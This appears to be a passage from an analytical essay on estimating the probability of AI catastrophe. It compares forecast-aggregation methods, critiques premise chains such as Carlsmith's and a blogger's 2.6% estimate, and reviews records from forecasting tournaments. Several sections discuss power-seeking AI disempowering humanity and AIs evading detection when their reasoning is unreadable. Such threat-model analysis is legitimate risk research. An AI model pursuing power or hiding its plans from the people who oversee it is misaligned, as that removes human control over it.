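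Some evidence supports averaging log-odds. *Aggregating forecasts* summarises work by Satopää and colleagues, who averaged forecasters' log-odds and then scaled up the average by a factor fitted to the data. On real forecasts, this method had a better Brier score (a measure of the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes) than the mean, the median and some more elaborate methods. But nobody can fit such a factor to human extinction, and its value matters a lot, since a factor of 2 would turn the cluster thinker's 21% into 7%. One person's four perspectives also may not behave like four forecasters.

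*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) surveys these methods and others, including some that use imprecise probabilities, and evaluates them partly by the goals they might serve. If the goal is to estimate the probability of catastrophe when one of several accounts may be right, the plain average seems the better choice. In the cluster thinker's case, though, the method matters less than the weight she gives the abstract argument, since changing the method moves her estimate by at most 10 points and dropping the argument moves it by at least 27.

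### Wide margins and wrong models

So far the weights have been invented. Karnofsky proposed a formula for them, based on how much each model's answer might change if someone improved the model. If model *i* estimates the value of an action at *eᵢ*, and the standard deviation of the improved answer is *uᵢ*, the combined estimate is

E = (*e₁*/*u₁*² + *e₂*/*u₂*² + …) / (1/*u₁*² + 1/*u₂*² + …)

Statisticians call giving less weight to less certain estimates precision weighting, and here it is a mathematical version of sandboxing. Karnofsky's example is a guess that a donation will save 10^44 lives, when a better estimate could be almost anything from about zero to 10^49. A guess that uncertain hardly changes what someone already believed about donations, however large the number is.

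Beckstead tested the formula on two models. The first estimates an action's value at 1,000 with an error of 10, and the second estimates it at 10,000 with an error of 100. The first gets a weight of 1/10², or 0.01, and the second gets 1/100², or 0.0001. The combined estimate is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 10,000)/0.0101, or about 1,089. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, since it implies that the value is almost certainly well above 1,000. He also saw no justification for the answer depending so much on which model has the smaller error. If the two errors were swapped, the combined estimate would be about 9,911.

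Karnofsky considered 1,089 reasonable because the first model implies a low value with far more certainty than the second implies a high one. He thought the example felt strange because the two ranges hardly overlap.

The answer is still hard to accept, because anyone who uses the formula would be nearly certain of a value that is practically ruled out under both models. The formula gives 1,089 an error of only about 10, but that value is above the first model's estimate by about 9 times that model's error, and below the second model's estimate by about 89 times that model's error.

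Beckstead's first instinct was to multiply each estimate by the probability that its model is right and add the results. This gives 5,500 if the two models are equally likely to be right. It gives 1,089 only if the second model has a 1% chance of being right, but the only reason we have to doubt that model is that its margin of error is ten times as wide as the first model's.

Cotton-Barratt suggested separating uncertainty about the numbers in a model from the possibility that the whole model is wrong. Karnofsky meant his margins to cover both, but a margin calculated from past cases covers only the first. Suppose the record of earlier technologies implies a 2% chance of catastrophe, give or take 1 point, and a theory implies 60%, give or take 20. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 2.1%. But someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that earlier technologies are the wrong comparison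 and the theory is right instead should estimate about 14%.

The record of technology can seem precise because there have been many inventions, but that doesn't show that AI resembles them. Beckstead's example therefore illustrates a problem with capping uncertain models based only on their margins of error. It makes sense to limit a vague argument's influence because it may well be wrong, but a precise comparison may be wrong too, and such a cap wouldn't account for that.

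### Losing support and gaining counterevidence

Halving or dropping an argument's weight is a response to undercutting evidence, which removes support for a conclusion without refuting it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock contrasts this with rebutting evidence, which is a reason to think the conclusion false.

In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not, which rebuts her conclusion. Then Simon, whom she considers very reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts her reason for believing Herbert, but it gives her no new reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. On Pollock's account, she should now return to her original conclusion, because her own observations support it again.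 That conclusion would be well reasoned but false, since Australia has black swans.

If the abstract argument for catastrophe is like Herbert's testimony, the failure of its system model is like Simon's remark. A person's remaining estimate of the risk depends on what else they know, since the failure doesn't show that AI is safe.

Suppose someone thought catastrophe was 10% likely before she heard the argument, and the argument multiplied her odds by 27, which took her to 75%. If the argument turns out to have no force, she returns to 10%. If it keeps enough force to multiply her original odds by 3, she should say 25%. But undercutting alone can't take her below 10%. For that she would need rebutting evidence, such as good reason to believe that training reliably gives AIs the goals their developers intend.

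But people don't always know what their beliefs rest on. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has argued that evidence can undercut a belief only in combination with the person's beliefs about what it is based on. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo 2018) rejects this and defends Pollock. On Sturgeon's view, the failure of the basement scenario may not undercut the fear of someone who doesn't realise her fear depends on it. Whoever is right, she needs to work out what persuaded her before she can tell how much support her fear has lost.

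### Where the estimate should settle

The woman in that example could return to her earlier estimate of 10%. Many people first thought about AI risk because of the argument, so they have no earlier estimate. If they set the argument aside, they need a default, and critics who ask them to be less confident often don't say what it should be.

The choice of default can determine whether the estimate should rise or fall. If someone puts the risk from AI at 30% and then decides that all her reasoning about AI was worthless, she should become more worried if the default is 50% and much less worried if it is 1%.

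In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that it is a fallacy to infer that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, and that extinction is just one distant possibility among many. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and if we treated them as though they were, we could lower the estimate just by listing more of them.

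Historical records can't supply a default either, because the result depends on which cases AI is compared to. Alexander got a risk near 0% by comparing AI to about a hundred major inventions, and near 100% by comparing it to about a dozen cases of a more intelligent species wiping out the one it came from. Choosing a default of 1% therefore requires an argument about which record is relevant.

Alexander recommends 50% for a question about which someone knows nothing, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This can't be a general rule for AI, because someone who gave 50% each to catastrophe, universal prosperity and nothing much changing would have probabilities that add up to 150%. Karnofsky noticed the same problem with habitually choosing moderate probabilities when one's confidence is low. The rule also has the same weakness as Cowen's list of possibilities, because the answer depends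 on how someone divides up the future. Alexander doesn't think people know nothing about AI, though, and his own estimate of the risk is 33%.

Karnofsky also pointed out that a probability doesn't show how much knowledge is behind it. He compared a bet on a fair coin with an investment in a business he knows little about. His best guess is that the business has a 60% chance of success, but he lowers this to 50% to be cautious. Both probabilities are then 50%, but an hour of research could easily change the second. Moving an estimate to 50% therefore doesn't show that it rests on little knowledge. Someone can instead keep an estimate of 5% and be ready to change it.

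A cluster thinker can make a subtler version of this mistake. Suppose she no longer trusts the abstract argument, but she only changes its figure from 90% to 50% and leaves its weight at 0.4. Her plain average is then 26%, whereas dropping the argument would make it 11%. She has treated an argument she considers uninformative as evidence for a fairly high risk, when it should get no weight.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* defends a more pessimistic default. It distinguishes tasks that usually succeed, such as flying a modern airliner, from tasks that usually fail, such as running a complicated new program for the first time. If aligning a superhuman AI is like the second kind, not understanding it is bad news. A company's head of security who believes that a system is insecure shouldn't feel better when told that he doesn't fully understand it.

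He gave the example of a hypothetical person whose model of AI implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and who lowers her estimate to 90% because the model could be wrong. To arrive at 90%, she must be about 82% sure of the model if she thinks the risk is 50% when it is wrong, or 91% sure if she thinks that risk is 1%. If she is only half sure of the model, she must think the risk is 81% when it is wrong. The risk when the model is wrong is again P(D | not M), and "most surprises are bad" is a reason to set it high.

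A commenter objected that nobody can call failure the default without a model, and that critics dispute the usual model, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal. The researcher agreed that his claim needed a model. He had only wanted to show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify optimism, and he seems right about that. But someone whose model has failed can't use a default that relies on the same model.

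None of these defaults is neutral. The best available estimate comes from the reasons that remain after the failed model is discarded. In the invented examples, that estimate is 30% for the sequence thinker, or 50% once she accounts for neural networks, and 11% for the cluster thinker. The estimates differ because the remaining reasons differ, and each person should expect further evidence to change hers.

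### Whether a lack of proof counts against a claim

A related dispute arose in 2026 after Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought they were overconfident. His own estimate of the chance of extinction from misaligned AI was 2.6%, which he still considered alarming. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a MIRI researcher replied that 2.6% was itself a very confident estimate, and more extreme than the average expert's.

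A commenter pointed out that people often judge confidence by how far an estimate is from what they would expect beforehand. If someone gave an obscure AI blogger a 55% chance of winning the next US presidential election, we would call the estimate wildly overconfident, even though it is close to 50%.

The default therefore also determines who is overconfident. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 9 to justify 90%, and by a factor of 37 in the other direction to justify 2.6%, so the blogger's 2.6% is more extreme than an estimate of 90%. Someone who starts at 1% needs a factor of less than 3 to reach 2.6% and a factor of 891 to reach 90%, so the blogger is being cautious.

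The researcher also objected to criticising an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive. He called this a problem with the evidence, not the idea. Another commenter replied that it sounded like a problem with the idea. The researcher then imagined someone proposing a wild theory before telescopes were invented and supporting it with a convoluted argument. A listener who thought the theory 1% likely may still think so after hearing the argument. But she doubts the theory because it seemed unlikely to begin with, and the bad argument isn't a further reason against it.

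The commenter's better reply was that a leading expert who writes a whole book on a theory will presumably put the best arguments in it, so an unconvincing book counts against the theory more than if nobody had looked for arguments. The researcher accepted that missing evidence can count against a claim, but only if we would expect to find that evidence if the claim were true. He described the book as a short introduction for the general public and said MIRI expects agreement about AGI to be hard to get before AGI arrives.

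How much an estimate should fall when experts haven't produced a convincing case for a danger depends on how likely they would be to produce one if the danger were real and if it weren't. Suppose someone starts at 10% and puts those chances at 60% and 20%. The absence of a convincing case is then half as likely if the danger is real (40% against 80%), so her estimate should fall to about 5%. If she thinks a case would be almost equally hard to produce either way, and puts the chances at 25% and 20%, her estimate should fall only to 9.4%.

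The same test applies to the old system model. Someone who expected a real danger to be easy to demonstrate should lower their estimate at least a little, because the best-known demonstration depended on the wrong kind of AI. Someone who never expected a demonstration in advance has less reason to lower theirs. But they can't use that expectation to support a high estimate either, because a demonstration would be just as absent if there were no danger.

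## Chains of premises that depend on the same architecture

The sequence thinker of 2008 had only one conditional probability to look up when her system model failed. Most real chains have several premises, and a change of architecture can alter all of them at once. The resulting estimate can be higher or lower, because the method has no built-in bias towards alarm. MIRI uses a handful of explicit premises to defend a risk above 90%, while other people have used rather similar premises to arrive at 5% or less.

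### Two chains with low estimates

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

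| Premise | Probability | Possible effect of the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Some methods need more insight or computing power than others |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised programs might do the same work |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training selects for good behaviour without directly controlling objectives |
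| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier failures may be more or less visible |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | Faster improvement leaves less time to respond |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very little |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. With low and high figures for each premise, his result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's, and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, or about 4% after correcting one premise.

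Carlsmith's estimate isn't pure sequence thinking, because when he chose his six probabilities he tried to allow for two doubts that none of the premises covers. The scenario struck him as one very specific way things could go, and visions of that kind usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with already worried about it. The same doubts may therefore have influenced several of the probabilities.

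Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% by listing five things that could prevent a catastrophe. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, he gave a 70% chance that researchers find better methods in time. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that people shut AI down after a near miss, and finally a 20% chance that a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity anyway. A catastrophe requires all five to fail:

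0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

He gave about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment, such as deliberate misuse. His 2.6% estimate has no end date, whereas Carlsmith's 5% covers only the period to 2070, so their estimates for the same period would be further apart.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several stages tend to be too low, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can commit it by not updating enough on the assumption that the earlier stages happened. She may also be reluctant to give any stage a probability near 1, so each extra stage lowers the product. Or she may overlook ways the outcome could happen without some of her stages.

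A well-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump would probably not win the Republican nomination because he would have to survive a series of stages. But a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, which makes him more likely to survive the later ones too.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) applied this criticism to the 5% estimate. He argued that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, the answer will drift towards 1 in 2^*n*, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had also published a three-premise version of his argument. Soares noticed that 5% falls between the two figures and worried that the estimate mostly reflected the argument's format.

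There is little evidence that the number of premises determined the answer. If it had, Carlsmith's short version should have given a much higher figure than his long one, but its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. This isn't a strong defence of the long version, since Carlsmith deliberately kept the two consistent. Soares's own numbers are more informative. He put 85%, 95% and 95% into the short version and got 77%, then tried the long version and got 69%. Lengthening the chain lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by 8 points. He and Carlsmith are about 70 points apart, and most of that gap comes from their disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people would recover from a failure.

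Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises can mislead, but he pointed out that short ones can too, because they hide how many things must be true. In a reply published with Soares's comments, he imagined someone predicting that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone who judged that prediction as a single claim might not notice how much it requires. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument into as many claims as it really contains. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, including them would at most roughly double his estimate, leaving it far below 77%.

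The multiplication itself is valid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and this is true however closely the events are connected. A forecaster who follows the rule can go wrong only by putting in bad numbers or by treating an optional stage as necessary. Bentham's Bulldog relied on this when he defended his chain. He knew about the fallacy, and said that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the other safeguards had failed.

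Soares's most useful point was that people can also divide survival into stages. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. A forecaster who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, though she has been just as moderate about each step as Carlsmith was. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, for example if alignment proved easy enough for less competent researchers, and he is surely right. But the example shows that a forecaster can raise or lower her estimate by choosing which outcome to divide. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar complaint about Carlsmith's framing. The reviewer thought that asking how people might avoid catastrophe, rather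 than how they might reach a state where it is extremely unlikely, could bias everyone's estimates downwards.

Pessimists can therefore commit the fallacy too. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist called Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change once people can no longer correct an AI. He says that even if they prepare for three-quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first critical try. His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether he is using the same reasoning he criticises in others. If people had an independent 75% chance of handling each of 24 changes, their chance of handling all of them would be only 0.1%. But the chances may not be independent, because an AI that copes well with the first ten changes may have learned something general that helps with the rest.

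### The rebuttal of the 2.6% estimate

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by a MIRI researcher, finds all three mistakes in the blogger's chain. It objects first to his remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. It argues that someone imagining a world where several particular safeguards have already failed is deep in an inside view and can't fall back on a generally cautious number. It also shows that the same habit can produce alarm. A forecaster who modestly gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of extinction.

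The researcher's best objection is that the chain counts some reasons for optimism twice. Bentham's Bulldog expects ordinary training to make AI safe, and if it fails, he expects researchers to succeed with methods that include further training, more varied test environments and reading the model's written reasoning. Several of these were already among his reasons for confidence in ordinary training. He gives each stage a 70% chance of success, which makes the chance that one or the other works 91%. The researcher suggested judging them together as one stage. If the evidence supports only a 70% chance for that combined stage, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 8.6%.

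The researcher was less convincing about near misses. He listed five things that must happen for a near miss to save people: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they join together to stop it, they win, and they keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about a third, not 60%. But this is also a multiple-stage argument. People will notice and unite against an AI that does something frightening enough, so the later steps should have higher probabilities than the first. Even if we accept his figure of one third, the blogger's estimate rises only to about 4%.

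The researcher added routes the chain leaves out. People might gradually lose control as AIs outcompete them, or one hostile AI might hold humanity hostage even if most others are safe. He recommended replacing the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. That would prevent double counting, but it has the drawback Carlsmith described. "It might be fine" covers easy alignment, difficult alignment and an AI that fails to outcompete people, and a forecaster who judges them together may not consider any of them properly.

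### One architecture behind every premise

Neither side in these disputes paid much attention to architecture as something that could connect the stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument for catastrophe has five premises and that advanced AI will have one of two architectures, which are equally likely. Under the first, each premise has a 95% chance of being true. Under the second, each has a 60% chance. Once the architecture is known, the premises are independent of each other. The probability that all five are true is then

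0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ = 0.5 × 0.774 + 0.5 × 0.078 = 0.43

A forecaster who overlooks the architecture will give each premise the average of 95% and 60%, which is 77.5%, and multiply the five probabilities together to get 28%. Each probability is correct on its own, but she should multiply the probabilities of each premise given the earlier ones. Every premise that turns out to be true is evidence for the first architecture, which makes the next premise more likely.

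| Premise | Probability, given that the earlier ones are true | Chance of the first architecture once this one is true too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 61% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 86% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 91% |

The five probabilities in the middle column multiply to 43%, as they should. The forecaster who got 28% didn't update on the earlier stages, which is the first mistake Yudkowsky describes.

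If developers settle on the second architecture, the correct estimate drops to 0.6⁵, or 8%. If the forecaster thinks this news affects only the first premise, she will change 77.5% to 60%, leave the rest of the column alone and get 33%. That is four times too high, because she estimated the other four numbers on the assumption that the first architecture was probably the real one. She has to estimate every premise again. She would also have to do so if developers settled on the first architecture, which would raise the correct estimate to 77%.

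Carlsmith suggested a way to avoid this mistake in his exchange with Soares. If Trump's skill as a campaigner links the stages of the nomination, he said, it should be a premise with its own probability. He suggested a few similar links in the argument about AI, such as a fast takeoff or Yudkowsky being right about things in general, but he thought the ease of alignment has little real connection to when AI arrives. Architecture seems to be an exception, because it affects both how soon people can build a capable system and whether they can tell what the system is trying to do. A forecaster can therefore write out a separate chain for each architecture, multiply the probabilities in each chain, and weight the results by how likely each architecture is.

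A new architecture may raise some premises and lower others. Imagine someone who held Carlsmith's six probabilities before she knew that AI would come from deep learning. She might raise premise 1 from 65% to 85% because capable systems now seem more likely by 2070, and premise 3 from 40% to 60% because nobody can inspect a network's goals. These two changes would double her estimate to 10%. But she might also think that large data centres and a long series of public models give people more warning and more time to react. If she therefore lowers premise 4 from 65% to 50% and premise 5 from 40% to 25%, her estimate is 4.8%, close to where it started. The revised numbers are invented, and someone else might move premises 4 and 5 the other way. But anyone who revises only the premise about alignment has implicitly assumed that the others stay the same.

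Optimistic chains have the same weakness. The MIRI researcher thought methods might change several times before superintelligence, after which training on human ratings could seem as obsolete as writing an AI's goals by hand. A commenter answered that Bentham's Bulldog had used the technique's name loosely to mean current alignment methods in general, and the researcher checked with him and agreed. On that reading, the chain depends less on one technique but still relies on methods developed for today's models. Future architectures also came up when Bentham's Bulldog defended his estimate in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), where he treated the success of current training as a reason for optimism.

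If developers switched to systems that reason in strings of numbers instead of readable words, three safeguards in his estimate could weaken together. Ordinary training might become less reliable, since nobody could check the reasoning behind good behaviour. Researchers would lose one of their main tools for improving that training, and people would be less likely to catch an AI planning something. If the chances that these safeguards work fell from 70%, 70% and 60% to 40%, 40% and 30%, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to 18%. Changing only the figure for ordinary training would raise it to just 5%.

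Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, is a rare public example of someone reassessing a whole chain of premises. A year earlier, Liam Robins had estimated the risk by giving probabilities to claims that contradict the case for doom. He now lowered the probability that "AGI isn't coming soon" from 15% to 5% and the probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, both of which made doom more likely. But he raised the probability that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it from 20% to 30%, because a year of alarming but limited incidents had persuaded him that the danger would probably emerge gradually. He left most of the other claims unchanged, and the chain's result rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%.

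His overall estimate rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%. In the first version he had cut the chain's answer by a factor of about eleven, partly because past predictions of doom had failed and because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. He now rejected both reasons. With the old discounts, the new chain would have given him roughly 4%. He kept only the discount for the opinion of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and he weakened it. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. He gave that estimate 60% of the weight and his own chain 40%. He admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary, though it affected his final number more than any change he had made to the premises.

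## What forecasting records show about each style

Robins gave superforecasters 60% of the weight in his estimate because of their outstanding records. Such records might also show whether cluster thinking or sequence thinking produces better probabilities, but nobody seems to have sorted forecasters by style and scored them on AI questions. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from a long study of political experts, a tournament on global risks and a few well-documented predictions about AI.

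### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. *Expert Political judgment*, by the economist Jason Collins, describes the method. Each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or growth might be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

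Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well someone separates the events that happen from those that don't. A standard way to calculate both is to group forecasts by their stated probability. If a forecaster gives probability *fₖ* to *nₖ* events, a fraction *oₖ* of those events happen, and a fraction *b* of all *N* events happen, then

calibration error = Σ *nₖ*(*fₖ* − *oₖ*)² / *N*

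discrimination = Σ *nₖ*(*oₖ* − *b*)² / *N*

Two forecasters, Anna and Carla, might predict the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Anna gives every event a 30% chance, so her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is zero. Carla gives 100% to 25 events, of which 20 happen, and 0% to the other 75, of which 10 happen. Her calibration error is 0.023, but her discrimination is 0.083. Her Brier score is 0.15 and Anna's is 0.21, where lower is better. An overconfident forecaster with a good theory can therefore beat a cautious one who knows nothing about the individual cases.

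Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it to every subject, and "foxes", who know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together information that sometimes conflicts. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the foxes did better on both measures. LeCompte adds in *Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs predicted too much change, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who derives an enormous upheaval from a single idea.

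Foxes resemble cluster thinkers, but hedgehogs are a poor match for sequence thinkers. A sequence thinker can build a new model for each question and revise any step of it, as Carlsmith did with his six premises, whereas a hedgehog applies the same idea to every question. Foxes were also more willing to change their minds, remember their mistakes and see the case for other outcomes, so their advantage may have come from those habits rather than from combining perspectives.

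Both groups also forecast less accurately than simple rules that extended the recent past into the future, and much less accurately than sophisticated statistical models. Statistical models are about as explicit as reasoning gets, so the study counts against using personal judgement to extend one idea, but not against explicit models in general, at least where there is plenty of data to fit them to, which there is not for AI catastrophes.

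Tetlock tried to make experts more open-minded by showing them alternative scenarios before they made their forecasts. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories and their scores stayed the same, while foxes gave too many of the scenarios too much probability and did worse. A cluster thinker who reads a dozen vivid stories about AI could also give too many of them too much probability.

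Tetlock became interested in the subject after watching political advisers explain away their errors about the Soviet Union. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he recalled that liberals had been sure Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side learned much from being wrong. Critics of MIRI make a similar complaint about its theory.

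### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock went on to study superforecasters in a project sponsored by the US intelligence community, according to Knowledge at Wharton's interview about *Expert Political Judgment*. In 2022 he and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. For the long-range forecasts, which could not be scored until 2100, they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

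The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together. The tournament also produced separate figures for AI.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists in the last row are AI experts, and those in the first two are experts on any of the risks. The organisers counted an outcome as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Permanent disempowerment didn't count, so these figures are lower than the same people's p(doom) would be.

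The difference between the groups may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The answer format could matter too. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave a median risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

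In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. They say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners, but think it makes more sense if people look for confirmation of their existing views when a question won't be settled for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

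Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would support the low estimates if the same skill helped people predict extinction, but these participants may only have been better at knowing the superforecasters' opinions. One commenter on the announcement noted that some forecasters with especially strong recent results, such as the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he was worried himself.

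### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

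| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would have been wrong about everything in the table. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but that assumes the questions were independent. The true ratio is probably much closer to the 2 or 4 to 1 that a single question gives.

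The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes a year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

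As in Tetlock's earlier study, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that good prediction systems combine several models and keep any one from dominating, because a median limits the effect of extreme answers. But a median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares. One superforecaster later recalled that many of the others had suspected AI progress was hype, like earlier hype that had ended in disappointment. An outside view based on decades of history misled them.

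Superforecasters would presumably have given a higher risk of extinction if they had expected faster progress, but perhaps not much higher. Among those who answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a median of 1% for human extinction. Among the 20 or so experts who answered, the figures were 2% and 6%. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore remained even when both assumed that AGI was coming. That part of the gap must have come from their views on what such an AI would do, or on whether people could stop it, and the benchmark results don't test either.

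### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May of that year. One question asked where AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of panel members stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

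The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates make AGI sound nearer than the panel thought, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which for the experts is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

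The superforecasters' new answers still imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The respondents and definitions differ between the two sets of forecasts, and definitions matter a lot. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 2022 superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", defined differently, would exist by 2060.

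On one near-term question the groups had reversed positions, with superforecasters expecting faster progress than experts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The median superforecaster expected this length to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026 they expected about three and a half hours. METR measured three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed.

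Specialists who follow AI closely have also underestimated how fast it would improve. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her 14 January forecasts of AI's programming ability in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, so people who keep having to revise in the same direction are probably reacting too little each time.

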